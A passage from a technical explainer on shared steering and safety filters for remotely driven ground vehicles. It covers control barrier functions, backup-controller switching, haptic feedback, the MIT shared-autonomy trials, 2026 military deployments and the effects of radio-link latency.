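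If the operator keeps requesting +2 m/s² at α = 1, the braking increases to about 2.6 m/s² after one second, when the vehicle is travelling at 8 m/s, and to about 3.2 m/s² after two seconds, at 5 m/s. The vehicle then creeps towards the obstacle more and more slowly without touching it.

With a single control such as acceleration, the computer only has to apply an upper limit. With steering and braking together, many combinations may be safe, and the computer finds the one closest to the operator's command by minimising the squared difference between the two while obeying the safety rule. Engineers call this kind of problem a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) is a standard reference for the method.

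The filter depends heavily on the choice of h. If h were only the distance to the obstacle, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the rule would not limit the accelerator until it was too late. Including the stopping distance in h solves this for braking. The right formula is harder to find for more complicated vehicles. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) treats this problem and the limits of actuators as separate extensions of the basic theory.

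The filter may calculate a limit that the vehicle's actuators cannot meet. On loose ground, for example, the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s² while the computer's calculation still uses 4 m/s². When the calculated margin has fallen to 1 m at 10 m/s, the rule requires braking at 3.6 m/s². No command can then satisfy both the rule and the vehicle's actual braking limit, and engineers call the problem infeasible.

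A designer can leave room for such errors by assuming weaker brakes or choosing a smaller α, but either choice causes more nuisance activations. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes barrier functions that adjust to changing control limits and to noise in the vehicle's motion, and demonstrates them on adaptive cruise control.

### Switching to a backup controller

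A switching controller passes on the operator's command unchanged until the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set, then replaces the command completely. In the example, the operator requests +2 m/s² and gets it for almost half a second. The margin reaches zero at 11 m/s with the obstacle 15 m away, and the backup controller brakes at the full 4 m/s². The acceleration changes by 6 m/s² in a single step, whereas the barrier filter at α = 1 would have begun with gentle braking.

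Barrier filters are one form of runtime assurance, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes. A primary controller issues the commands, and a safety filter checks them while the vehicle is running. The primary controller may be a human operator or software too complex for engineers to prove safe, such as a neural network.

The Simplex architecture switches from the primary controller to a backup when a monitor detects that the vehicle is about to leave the safe set. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. The F-16's Auto GCAS works this way, with the pilot as the primary controller and an automatic roll and pull-up as the backup.

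The main advantage is that engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, because the safety case depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses the same division to isolate the unverified parts of a spacecraft's control system. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to add confidence, and that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

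The backup manoeuvre must also end in a state where the vehicle can remain safe. A ground vehicle or hovering drone can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup might end in a circle through clear air. The computer therefore checks where the predicted manoeuvre ends as well as whether its path is clear. A longer manoeuvre can save the vehicle in more situations, but prediction errors grow with its length.

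A manoeuvre that prevents one accident may cause another kind of harm. Hobbs and colleagues use the word "innocuity" for the requirement that the safety mechanism have no unacceptable effects on the rest of the system. For example, stopping a military vehicle in front of an obstacle could leave it in view of an enemy, which a monitor that checks only for collisions would not take into account.

The designer must also decide when the operator gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the vehicle is back inside the safe set. If the operator is still giving the dangerous command, the vehicle immediately returns to the boundary and the backup takes over again. This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators and make the ride rough. It is a real risk in the stopping example because full braking from the boundary holds the margin at exactly zero all the way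 to the obstacle, so a tiny measurement error could switch control either way.

A latched system keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time or a clear path ahead. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Latching prevents rapid switching between the operator and the backup, but the operator has to wait longer to regain control. The system can instead blend the two commands near the safety boundary, but this needs its own safety check, as any blend does.

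### Resistance felt through the controls

The methods so far change the command after the operator gives it. In haptic shared control, a motor in the wheel or stick instead applies a force to the operator's hand, based on the danger the computer calculates. The operator still sets the position of the control, and that position remains the command.

Suppose the operator holds the wheel 6° to the right and the computer calculates that 4° to the left would be safe. A motor that adds 0.2 newton-metres for each degree of difference would apply 2 newton-metres of torque to the left, because the two angles are 10° apart. The wheel moves towards the safe angle if the operator relaxes, but an operator who has seen something the sensors missed can hold it in place with a firmer grip.

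The operator can feel from the force that the computer has detected a danger, which way it lies and how serious it is. If the correction is silent, the operator has only a wheel still turned 6° right and a vehicle taking a different path, and may conclude that the steering has failed or that the link is slow, and turn the wheel further. Guler and colleagues cite human-factors research in which people agreed more, and were more satisfied, with assistance they could feel or see than with a hidden blend.

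Zhang and Khurshid review several designs for drones in which the operator feels a force on the control stick. The force usually points away from the most dangerous object, and its strength depends on the risk. Brandt and Colton based it on the time left before a collision at the current velocity, and their operators had fewer collisions and took no longer to finish the task. Hou and Mahony used a stick that physically stopped the operator from giving a command that would cause a collision.

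With an ordinary force-feedback stick, the protection fails if the operator pushes through the force, perhaps by mistake or out of alarm. A stick that the operator cannot push through lets the computer overrule the operator, but a false detection then leaves the operator unable to move the vehicle in that direction. Over a slow radio link, the force may also arrive too late, so that the operator feels resistance only after the vehicle has reached the danger.

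### What "minimally invasive" means

Engineers often describe a safety filter as minimally invasive. Hobbs and colleagues use the term for a mechanism that interferes with the primary controller only when it has to. Their suggested measures include how long the filter is active, how much it changes the command, how close to danger the vehicle is when it acts, and how large a safe set it leaves the operator.

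These measures can conflict. A switching controller intervenes only at the last moment, so it is active for less time, but it changes the command completely. A barrier filter makes smaller changes sooner. In the stopping example at α = 1, an operator holding a steady 10 m/s feels the first braking 22.5 m from the obstacle, although the vehicle could still stop from 12.5 m. If the operator meant to brake late to stop close behind a wall for cover, the vehicle would start slowing 10 m too early.

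The smallest correction can feel wrong to the operator because the computer's numerical measure of the difference between two commands may not match the difference the operator cares about. The computer may turn the wheel slightly instead of braking more firmly because the turn is numerically smaller, even when the operator would much rather have braked and kept to the path.

### A trial with 83 drivers

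*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of filter in a racing simulator. The study, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, is civilian, but it is a rare direct test of how people experience these interventions when driving near a vehicle's limits.

Both filters used the same neural network, which the team trained for over three weeks by letting software drive the simulated car into dangerous situations. The network took in 133 numbers describing the car and its surroundings and estimated how much room the car would keep from the track edge and the other car if it drove as safely as possible from then on. The team had no equations for the simulated car's motion, so the filters could not use a physics model, and the safety of their corrections depended on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

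The switching filter took over completely when the estimated safety margin reached zero. The other filter applied a barrier rule 30 times a second. A command passed if it preserved at least 70% of the current estimated margin. Otherwise, the computer tried 2,000 commands on the line between the driver's command and the network's emergency command, and chose the passing command nearest the driver's. This amounts to blending the two commands with the smallest K, the emergency command's share, that passes the check. The researchers had first tried searching all possible commands for the smallest change to the driver's command, but errors in the network made the results less safe.

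The 83 participants drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their assigned filter or none, then five more minutes without help. The two filter groups had 29 people each, and the unassisted group had 25. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in the second session, so that expecting help would affect all groups alike.

The barrier filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305 on the researchers' scale. Drivers using the barrier filter felt significantly more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. This suggests that the size and smoothness of the changes mattered more to them than how often the filter intervened.

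Drivers left the track significantly less often with the barrier filter than with no assistance, but they did not have significantly fewer collisions with the other car. The researchers suggest this was partly because the filter was trained without assuming that the other driver would try to cause a crash. A filter built on that assumption would have made overtaking impossible. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

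The unassisted drivers reported the strongest sense of control, but the difference between them and the barrier-filter group was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the barrier filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because a comparison of groups this size could miss a modest loss. Both filters also displayed arrows showing how they were changing the steering and pedals, so the ratings do not show how drivers would have felt about corrections made without that display.

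The team trained and tested the filters on the same circuit in ideal weather. The simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel the car braking or sliding. In the last session, which had no assistance, both filter groups averaged slower laps than in the session before, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers take them as a possible sign that drivers had begun to rely on the filters.

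## Shared steering of remotely driven ground vehicles

A soldier who steers a vehicle over a radio link sees a flat, delayed picture and can't feel the ground, whereas the drivers in the racing trial sat in a simulator with a clear view of the track. The best-documented test of shared steering under such remote conditions used a Kawasaki Mule that Anderson, Karumanchi and Iagnemma converted at MIT, with funding from the US Army Research Office and DARPA.

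MIT News' *Mechanical engineers develop an 'intelligent co-pilot' for cars* (2012) describes a demonstration in a field in Saline, Michigan. A researcher told the remote operator to hold the wheel straight with a barrel ahead. The vehicle steered itself around the barrel and returned control once the danger had passed. The onboard computer chose a gap between the obstacles and predicted how hard the vehicle would have to steer to get through it. The harder the vehicle would have to steer, the more of the steering the computer took over. The planning and steering used geometry and a physics model, not machine learning.

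### Dividing open ground into channels

The computer first uses a laser scan to draw a box around each obstacle. It treats the vehicle as a single point, so it enlarges every box by half the vehicle's length and width. It also shifts the boxes towards the vehicle, because sensing takes about 0.1 seconds and a steering command needs about 0.3 seconds to take effect. At 2 m/s, the vehicle covers 0.8 m in that time.

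Next, the computer joins the corners of the boxes with straight lines until triangles cover all the free ground. The standard method it uses, constrained Delaunay triangulation, keeps the obstacles' edges as sides of triangles and avoids long, thin triangles where it can. A triangle with one side along an obstacle has two open sides, so a vehicle can only enter through one and leave through the other. A triangle whose corners touch three different obstacles has three open sides and works like a fork in a road.

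A chain of neighbouring triangles forms a channel. All paths through one channel pass the obstacles on the same sides, and mathematicians call such a family of paths a homotopy. Two barrels ahead, for example, create four channels, because the vehicle can pass both on the left, both on the right, or weave between them in two ways.

The computer gives each channel a penalty score and picks the lowest. In the 2012 design, every step from one triangle to the next adds:

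penalty = k₁ · length + k₂ / width + k₃ · turn

The length is the distance across the triangle, the width is the narrowest clearance at that step, and the turn is the change in direction. Suppose the designer sets the three weights at 1 point per metre of length, 12 points divided by the width in metres at each step, and 0.1 points per degree of turning. A channel 20 m long, with two steps that are each 2 m wide and a total of 40° of turning, scores 20 + 12 + 4, or 36 points. A channel 24 m long, with two steps that are each 6 m wide and a total of 20° of turning, scores 24 + 4 + 2, or 30 points. The computer picks the second channel, which is longer but has the lower score because it leaves the operator more room.

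In his thesis, Anderson added a penalty for channels that the vehicle could enter only by using nearly all of its tyre grip. He also built a second planner, which finds the best single path on a grid and then widens it into a channel. This planner can account for moving obstacles and sloping road edges, but he demonstrated it only in simulation.

The score has no term for where the operator wants to go. Turning towards the left gap makes the left channel easier to reach, so the operator's steering may indirectly influence the computer's choice. But an operator who prefers a narrow gap for a reason the sensors can't detect, such as cover from enemy fire, has no direct way to tell the computer.

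### Why a channel and not a path

Most self-driving software of the time planned one path and steered along it. An assistance system that does the same treats any departure from that path as an error, even when the operator's path is just as safe. Anderson took his alternative from the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks, who proposed in 1938 that drivers stay within a "field of safe travel" rather than follow an exact line. The MIT computer therefore only keeps the vehicle within the edges of the channel.

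Other designers had tried to predict the operator's goal and help the vehicle reach it, giving more help as the prediction became more certain. Anderson objects that this can fail in an emergency. An operator who has not noticed a barrel keeps driving straight, so the goal is easy to predict but dangerous to pursue. If the operator swerves in alarm, the goal is hard to predict, and the system may reduce its help when the operator needs it most.

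Failing to notice a hazard is a common cause of crashes, at least on civilian roads. Anderson cites a US government sample of 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007, in which about 41% were attributed to recognition errors such as inattention, 34% to bad decisions, and 10% to poor vehicle handling.

In a simulation at 20 m/s, the computer enforced only the edges of the channel while the simulated operator held the wheel straight. The computer steered the vehicle past the obstacles but otherwise left the steering alone, so the vehicle drifted to the edge of the channel before the computer turned it back. A real operator would have straightened out in the open stretch. Still, by letting the vehicle travel near the edge, the method can leave less room for sensor errors than a path-following system that keeps the vehicle in the middle.

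### How the computer sets its share

Once the computer has a channel, it finds the gentlest path through it with a method called model predictive control. Twenty times a second, it uses equations for the vehicle's motion to calculate a series of steering commands for the next two seconds. It keeps the first command, discards the rest and repeats the calculation with new data.

The computer penalises a series of commands for tyre slip, large steering angles and quick changes of angle, but not for distance from the middle of the channel. The channel's edges limit where the vehicle may go, and the steering motor limits how far and how fast the wheels can turn. The computer can plan to cross an edge at a heavy penalty, so it can still choose a series of commands when none would keep the vehicle completely inside.

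The computer also uses tyre slip to measure danger. A tyre's slip angle is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. Sideways grip grows with this angle up to a critical value and then falls, so a vehicle close to that value is about to slide. The computer defines the threat as the largest front-wheel slip angle in its two-second forecast, so the threat depends on how hard the best escape would be. A barrel 5 m ahead poses little threat if a slight turn will clear it, but a serious one if the vehicle has to swerve at the limit of its grip.

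The threat determines K, the computer's share of the steering. Suppose K rises linearly from 0 at a slip of 2° to 1 at 6°. The computer then gets a quarter of the steering if the predicted slip peaks at 3°, and three quarters if it peaks at 5°. After a full takeover, the threat has to fall below a lower threshold before the operator gets any control back, which prevents rapid switching between operator and computer.

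The same number sets the force in the operator's steering wheel:

torque = k_max · K · (operator's angle − computer's angle)

k_max scales the result to the motor's strength. The wheel moves freely when there is no danger or when the two angles match, and resists most when the danger is high and the angles are far apart. Anderson intended this force only to inform the operator, because the vehicle's safety does not depend on it.

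Because the system still blends the operator's and the computer's commands, it can briefly steer the vehicle towards a barrel when the two choose to pass it on opposite sides. K then rises as the chosen channel becomes harder to reach, until the computer's command prevails. Anderson acknowledges that he has no formal proof that the shared system is stable.

### Twenty operators and 35 barrels

Anderson and colleagues first tested the system with one operator, who drove at about 13 km/h while the video went blank at random for up to two seconds. He hit an obstacle in all ten runs without assistance and in three of ten with it. The computer's share of control averaged 25%. All three collisions with assistance happened because the laser scanner had a blind spot of about 3 m around the vehicle, where the computer lost track of the barrels used as obstacles. When the team simulated perfect sensing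 in software, the vehicle had no collisions.

The main study was much larger. Anderson's thesis reports 1,200 runs by 20 operators, of which 960 counted towards the results and the rest were warm-ups. Anderson, Walker and Iagnemma later published the same main figures in a journal article, *Experimental Performance Analysis of a Homotopy-Based Shared Autonomy Framework* (2014).

The operators sat inside a nearby building so they could not see the vehicle. Their video arrived half a second late and froze at random for up to two seconds. The course was a fairly flat grass field, 50 m by 30 m, with 35 barrels in five rows. Each row had one opening slightly wider than the others, and the team moved the barrels between rounds so nobody could follow worn tracks or memorise the route.

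While driving, the operators watched a box on the screen that changed color about every two seconds. They had to press a button on the steering wheel when the box turned red and ignore it when it was white or blue. This second task measured how much attention they had left over from driving.

Each operator drove in four configurations, in random order:

- plain teleoperation, with no assistance;
- display only, where the screen showed the computer's channel and suggested steering but the operator did all the steering;
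- hidden assistance, where the computer shared the steering and gave no sign of it on the screen or in the wheel;
- the full system, with shared steering, the channel on the screen and force in the wheel.

The team scored each run by its time in seconds, plus 10 seconds for each barrel knocked over and 5 for each barrel brushed, with small adjustments for the button task. The three best operators won gift certificates worth $150, $100 and $50. After each of the three rounds, the operators rated the four configurations on scales from 1 to 5.

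The table compares the two configurations in which the operator steered alone with the two in which the computer shared the steering. The percentages come from the thesis and differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded averages.

| Measure | Operator alone | Shared steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run | 0.41 | 0.11 | −72% |
| Barrels brushed per run | 0.21 | 0.12 | −44% |
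| Average speed | 1.36 m/s | 1.72 m/s | +26% |
| Time to finish | 46.9 s | 35.4 s | −25% |
| Reaction time in the button task | 0.75 s | 0.69 s | −8.7% |
| Ease of avoiding barrels (1–5) | 2.8 | 4.0 | +43% |
| Confidence that the vehicle would do the right thing (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.7 | +44% |
| Sense of control (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.4 | +12% |

Anderson's abstract gives a larger drop in collisions, 78%, because it compares only the full system with plain teleoperation. Operators using the full system still had about one collision every ten runs.

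The averages in the table correspond to about 197 collisions in 480 scored runs without shared steering and 53 in 480 runs with it. That difference is convincing, particularly because the operators also drove faster with shared steering. The smaller effects are less certain. The statistical tests appear to treat all 960 runs as independent, but 20 people produced them and one person's runs tend to resemble each other, so the tests would overstate how certain the results are.

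The reaction times need particular caution because operators with shared steering pressed the button sooner but also pressed it more often when they should not have. The rate of false presses rose from 0.03 to 0.05. Anderson suggests that operators had more attention to spare, but calls the idea tenuous. They may instead have pressed more hastily.

With the full system, the computer did 43% of the steering on average, much more than the 25% in the first test. Anderson presents this as a small intervention for such a large benefit, but it is nearly half the steering. The average also doesn't show whether the computer made mild corrections constantly or took full control less than half the time and otherwise left the steering to the operator.

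Surprisingly, the operators felt more in control when the computer was changing their steering, whereas in the racing trial the unassisted group reported the strongest sense of control. One likely reason is that a racing driver with a clear view can put the car where they want it, while an operator watching video with a half-second delay often can't. Assistance may therefore bring the vehicle's path closer to the one the operator intended.

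### What the display and the steering force added

The display and the force in the wheel made much less difference than the shared steering. Together they reduced collisions by 13%, which was not statistically significant, and had no clear effect on speed. They made the operators' steering about 9% more variable, partly because the motor turned the wheel while the operator let it move.

The operators found the display more helpful than the force, rating them 3.7 and 3.2 out of 5. Adding both to shared steering lowered their confidence in the vehicle by about 3%. Anderson suspects that some operators took the force as an order to turn the wheel, when he had meant it only to show what the computer was doing. After the first round, operators felt more in control with the feedback than without it, but with practice the difference shrank, and by the end of the second round most felt about the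 same either way.

These results support hiding the corrections from a practised operator. However, Anderson told MIT News that a driver who did not know about the system would likely just think they were "a talented driver". He warned that beginners could overestimate their skill, or lose some of it by depending on the assistance.

### Why some barrels still fell

Anderson gives three causes for the remaining collisions: the laser scanner still had a blind spot, the computer therefore had to remember where nearby barrels were, and it knew the vehicle's own position only to within about half a metre. The blind spot also caused most of the early collisions, according to the thesis, although MIT News attributed them to camera glitches. A short-range sensor would probably have prevented many of them.

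Speed was another cause, because the computer shared control of only the steering, and an operator could drive at a row of barrels too fast for the steering to respond in time. The steering motor turned the wheels at up to 31° per second, so the 66° turn from full left to full right took just over two seconds. At 1.72 m/s, the Mule covers 3.7 m in that time. The vehicle already had motors on its brakes and accelerator, and Anderson lists shared control of speed as a future improvement.

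The third cause was the physics model, which simplified how the tyres and vehicle behave. The operators' own choices probably mattered as well. Collisions rose towards the end of the last round, even with assistance. Anderson suggests that either the final layout was harder or operators who thought they had already lost the competition took less care.

### From a barrel course to combat

The study tested how well an operator and a computer share the steering when the obstacles are easy to detect. A barrel is solid, upright and stationary, so a laser scanner can measure it well. The field had no ditches, soft mud, dust or tall grass, which make hazards hard to detect off the road.

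The vehicle also moved at 1.72 m/s, little more than walking pace. At that speed, the vehicle in the stopping example would stop in less than 40 cm, compared with 12.5 m at 10 m/s, so errors in detecting an obstacle or predicting grip matter much less. In the first test, at roughly twice the speed of the main study, three of ten assisted runs ended in a collision. The course and the operator were different, so speed may not be the only reason for the collisions.

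Most of the operators had technical jobs, such as programmer, engineer or technical writer. The researchers had explained the control method to them in detail, and they had all practised on a similar course in the weeks before. A soldier may get much less instruction and may be tired, frightened or busy with another task. Watching for one red box also takes far less attention than searching a treeline for an ambush.

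The biggest difference between the study and combat is the value of avoiding a collision. In the study, hitting a barrel lost the operator ten seconds, and no run gave the operator a reason to hit one. In combat, an operator might want to push through a fence or scrape along a wall to get out of the line of fire. The MIT system tries to avoid every obstacle it detects, so it would steer against the operator. The study can't show how often this would happen or how much harm it would do.

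### Two steering wheels linked by motors

The University of Michigan built a system in which the operator and the automation shared control mainly through force in the steering wheel, a feature that was optional in the MIT design. The Automotive Research Center's *Quantifying the Benefits of Haptic Shared Control* describes the project, which ran from 2018 to 2020 and included two members from the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center and one from Ford.

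The team used a small off-road buggy and a ground control station, each with a motorised steering wheel. A controller linked the two wheels so that each motor turned its own wheel toward the position of the other. The remote operator could therefore steer the buggy and feel what was happening to the onboard steering wheel.

A person sitting in the buggy played the part of the automation, an arrangement that researchers call a Wizard of Oz experiment. This let the team study how two parties share a steering wheel without first building reliable self-driving software. But a person sees and reacts differently from a computer. The MIT scanner, for example, lost track of a barrel 3 m away, which a person would be unlikely to do.

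With linked wheels, the outcome when the operator and the person on board disagree depends partly on how firmly the person on board grips the wheel. If they hold firm, the buggy follows their steering and the operator feels strong resistance. If they relax, the onboard wheel moves towards the operator's angle. In the MIT vehicle, the outcome depended on the predicted threat instead.

This steering force can't guarantee that the vehicle stays in the safe set, because the operator can push through it. The automation, rather than the link, checks whether the operator's command is safe, and it can only push against the wheel.

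The project aimed to compare linked wheels with systems that hide the automation's actions from the driver. Its publications include papers on emergencies, faults in the automation and who should have control authority, so the research clearly covered disagreement between driver and automation. But the Automotive Research Center's summary describes only the research question and method. It gives no participant numbers or results, so it provides no evidence that linked wheels prevent crashes.

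### Other ways to set the computer's share

Sá, Neto and colleagues (2015), in *Fuzzy Shared Semi-Autonomous Control System For Military Vehicles*, proposed using fuzzy logic to set the computer's share of control. An engineer writes rules in everyday terms, such as "if the danger is high, intervene strongly". A situation can belong partly to more than one category. If it counts as 30% high danger and 70% medium, the program combines the rules for both in those proportions. The paper describes this as artificial intelligence, but such rules usually come from an engineer rather than from training data.

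Sá and colleagues define danger more broadly than Anderson does, including hostile military threats as well as manoeuvres that could make the vehicle unstable. In simulation, the computer's share of control rose with the level of threat, and they conclude that the vehicle would be safer. The rise is weak evidence for this, because the rules were written to produce it. Showing a benefit would require comparing crashes with and without the system.

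Giving the computer more control under attack is also debatable. A driver under fire may swerve hard on purpose, which the computer could misclassify as a loss of control. The vehicle would first need to detect the attack, which is much harder than detecting an obstacle such as a barrel.

*Shared Control With Obstacle Avoidance for UGVs* (El Bou, Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets one person supervise one or more uncrewed ground vehicles. The vehicles normally follow planned routes by themselves, but the person can step in with a joystick. The computer estimates the person's intention from a quantity that behaves like stored energy, and uses this estimate to continuously adjust how much influence the joystick has.

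The automatic part of the command combines steering along the planned route with a control barrier function that keeps the vehicle away from obstacles. The system blends this whole automatic part, including the collision protection, with the joystick command. A joystick command with a large weight could weaken the protection unless the blending rule prevents this.

El Bou and colleagues also prove that the combined system is asymptotically stable, meaning it settles towards its intended behaviour over time. Anderson had no such proof for his system. Stability doesn't guarantee a collision-free path, because a stable system can still hit something before it settles. El Bou's team tested the controller on a real robot in a cluttered indoor space and on simulated vehicles in a virtual warehouse, but not on military vehicles or rough ground.

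### Ground vehicles in the field in 2026

When MIT presented its system in 2012, Benjamin Saltsman of the vehicle parts company Eaton, who had not taken part in the research, told MIT News that it would need fewer sensors and less computing power than a fully autonomous vehicle. This made it look like the quicker route to practical use. But in most of the military ground vehicles that made news in 2026, software does the driving and a person steps in when needed.

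Khartiia, the Second Corps of Ukraine's National Guard, says that in its own trial an uncrewed ground vehicle drove 93% of a difficult route by itself, and the operator took over once, for 1.4 km. If that stretch was the remaining 7%, the route was about 20 km long. The claims come from a video by the corps' press service, relayed by 24tv.ua. The 24tv.ua report gives no figures for speed, collisions or near misses.

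A separate laser scanning system had already surveyed the vehicle's route and produced a 3D model of the terrain. During the run, software from Apex.AI used cameras to recognise the road, its edges and obstacles, and the onboard computer determined how to steer around them. The report calls this artificial intelligence but does not explain how the software learned to recognise obstacles or state whether a physics model was used to check its decisions.

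The operator can adjust the planned track or set the speed for part of the route. Andrii Kopach, who commands the corps' Lava battalion of unmanned systems, said the eventual aim is for one dispatcher to supervise several vehicles. The corps also wants to use the technology to evacuate wounded soldiers. Because the vehicle drives itself most of the way, it depends less on a constant Starlink satellite link, which matters when the enemy is jamming radio signals.

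In this arrangement, the person corrects the computer. The report does not say whether the computer also checks the person's commands during a takeover. This matters because an operator is most likely to take over where the software can't drive reliably. If manual control turns the protection off, the operator drives what may be the hardest part of the route without it. If the protection stays on, it may rely on the same cameras and software that performed poorly there.

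The same question arises with vehicles from Forterra, an American company whose AutoDrive software also runs on the tracked carrier that BAE Systems presented in October 2026. Military Times describes MAUL, a Ford F-250 pickup truck that Forterra converted for clearing mines. It has nobody in the driver's seat and can drive itself or take commands from an operator. The truck fires a rocket that pulls a line of explosives across a minefield. The explosives set off the mines in the truck's path, and the truck then drives through.

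Forterra demonstrated MAUL at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in an Army exercise from 17 to 28 August 2026. The truck shot down attacking drones with an automated turret as it drove itself through the area. That month, the Army also chose Forterra as a prime contractor for its programme of autonomous mine-clearing vehicles. At an exhibition in October, the company showed AutoDrive on another vehicle, Hypercraft's Razorback.

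A Forterra spokesperson told Military Times that the company had completed 88 missions to evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers, but this claim does not show how much of the driving the software did. The newspaper also reports, without giving a source, that more than 200 vehicles in active service use AutoDrive. Neither figure measures how often the vehicles crashed or an operator had to intervene.

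Military Times does not say whether AutoDrive checks commands when an operator drives MAUL manually. MAUL can switch between autonomous and manual driving, but a vehicle with both modes could still pass every manual command straight to the wheels. In mine clearing, such checks could get in the way, because an operator may need to push through wire or debris that a collision filter would treat as an obstacle. They could also help, because a cleared lane is a narrow channel between mines that a laser scanner can't detect, and a computer with an accurate record of the lane's position could stop an operator from steering out of it.

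## Delay and loss of the radio link

A remote operator steers using delayed video, and each command then takes more time to reach the vehicle. These two delays add up to the round-trip latency. An onboard computer avoids both, which is the strongest technical reason for putting collision protection on the vehicle.

### The stopping distance of a remote driver

The vehicle in the stopping example drives at 10 m/s and can stop in 12.5 m. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 1 second to react, and the brake command takes 0.2 seconds to travel back. The vehicle covers 15 m before it starts to brake, so it needs 27.5 m to stop. If an onboard safety filter applies the brakes instead, and takes 0.1 seconds to process the sensor data, the vehicle covers 1 m before it starts to brake and needs 13.5 m to stop.

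If an obstacle appears 20 m ahead, the filter stops the vehicle with 6.5 m to spare, while the remote driver hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s. The vehicle travels 10 m during the driver's reaction time and another 5 m during the link delay. A driver in the seat with the same reaction time would also hit the obstacle, at about 4.5 m/s.

A remote driver can compensate for latency by slowing down. To stop within 20 m, the driver must stay below 8 m/s with a latency of 0.5 seconds, or below 7 m/s with a latency of 1 second. With the onboard filter, the limit is about 12 m/s. *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications* (Witus, Hunt and Janicki, 2011) describes a similar restriction built into the controls of an unmanned ground vehicle. The software filtered the joystick commands and limited the rates the operator could command, depending on the latency.

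### Over-correction and weaving

Delay also disturbs ordinary steering. If the vehicle drifts off course and the operator turns it back at 10° per second, a latency of 0.5 seconds makes it turn 5° too far before the command to straighten out arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 10 m/s, it then moves sideways at almost 0.9 m/s. The operator steers back, overshoots again, and the vehicle weaves. Operators can make this worse by turning the wheel further when the vehicle seems not to respond.

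In *Driver Modeling for Teleoperation with Time Delay*, Vozar and Tilbury had 31 people at the University of Michigan use a gamepad to steer a simulated robot at 1 m/s along a track 2 m wide, with a constant delay of 0, 250, 500 or 750 milliseconds. A run scored 1 if the robot stayed exactly on the centreline and less the further it strayed. Scores fell as the delay grew. Two example runs scored 0.93 without delay and 0.77 at 750 milliseconds, but different people drove them, so the difference does not measure the average effect of delay.

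The researchers then described the steering with a short formula:

steering = Kp · error + Kd · rate of change of error

The error is how far from the centreline the robot will be in 1.25 seconds if it keeps going straight. Without delay, the best fit was a Kp (the strength of the response to the error) of 1.7 and a Kd (the strength of the response to its rate of change) of 0, so people reacted only to the error. With a delay of 750 milliseconds, both were 1.0. People had learned to react less strongly to the error and more strongly to how quickly it was growing or shrinking.

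An operator who does not adapt can lose control of the robot. For someone who reacts only to the error, one of the paper's conditions for stable steering simplifies to:

delay < 2 / (v · β · T · Kp)

Here v is the speed, β is the turn rate at full stick, and T is the look-ahead time of 1.25 seconds. With the values for undelayed driving, the limit is about 1.5 seconds at 1 m/s and about 0.75 seconds at 2 m/s. Meeting this condition does not guarantee stability, so the real limit may be shorter.

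When the delay exceeds about a second, many operators stop steering continuously. They send a short command, wait for the picture to show the result, and then send the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy prevents weaving, but the vehicle stands still much of the time.

Varying delays are harder to learn than constant ones, and Vozar and Tilbury cite earlier experiments in which people performed worse with them. In *Development and analysis of an operator steering model for teleoperated mobile robots*, Vozar, Storms and Tilbury (2016) found that people performed under a varying delay as expected under some equivalent constant delay. Engineers can therefore compare very different radio links by their equivalent constant delays.

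### Shared control under delay

The Automotive Research Center's *Teleoperation with Semi-Autonomous Behaviors and Latency* describes a follow-up project with US Army partners from 2014 to 2016. Justin Storms, Dawn Tilbury and a colleague had 20 people search a simulated 24 by 36 metre arena for marked boxes in two-minute trials. The robot could detect obstacles within 4 m but could not recognise the boxes, so the operator had to choose where to look. The latency was 400 or 800 milliseconds.

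In the assisted trials, the computer assumed that the operator would hold the present command for the next 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It used a physics model to find the command closest to the operator's that would avoid the obstacles. This reduced collisions at delays of both 400 and 800 milliseconds, and more so at 800. It also helped people search more of the arena at 800 milliseconds, but made little difference at 400. Looking 1 second ahead led to fewer collisions than looking 0.5 seconds ahead, but looking 1.5 seconds ahead brought almost no further improvement. The computer would need to look further ahead for a faster or heavier vehicle.

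A second study, also with 20 people, compared two locations for the computer. One version ran on the robot, where it had current sensor data but received the operator's commands late. The other ran at the operator's station, where it received commands at once but had to estimate the robot's present position from old data. The version at the station led to more collisions and 2.8% less area searched, because the errors in its estimates outweighed its quicker response.

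At a latency of 400 milliseconds, more participants nevertheless strongly agreed that they could control events when the computer was at the station. The projected path on their screens responded immediately to the stick, although the robot did not. An interface can therefore make operators feel more in control even though they have more collisions.

These results support onboard protection, but the robot, arena and delays were simulated, and the delays were constant. Better estimates might also narrow the gap between the two versions.

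### Showing the operator where the vehicle is now

A predictive display uses the last known position, the speed and the operator's recent commands to estimate where the vehicle is now. It either draws a ghost vehicle at that point in the old picture or shifts the whole picture to match the new viewpoint. At 10 m/s with a video delay of 0.3 seconds, the ghost would appear 3 m ahead of where the camera was when it recorded the picture.

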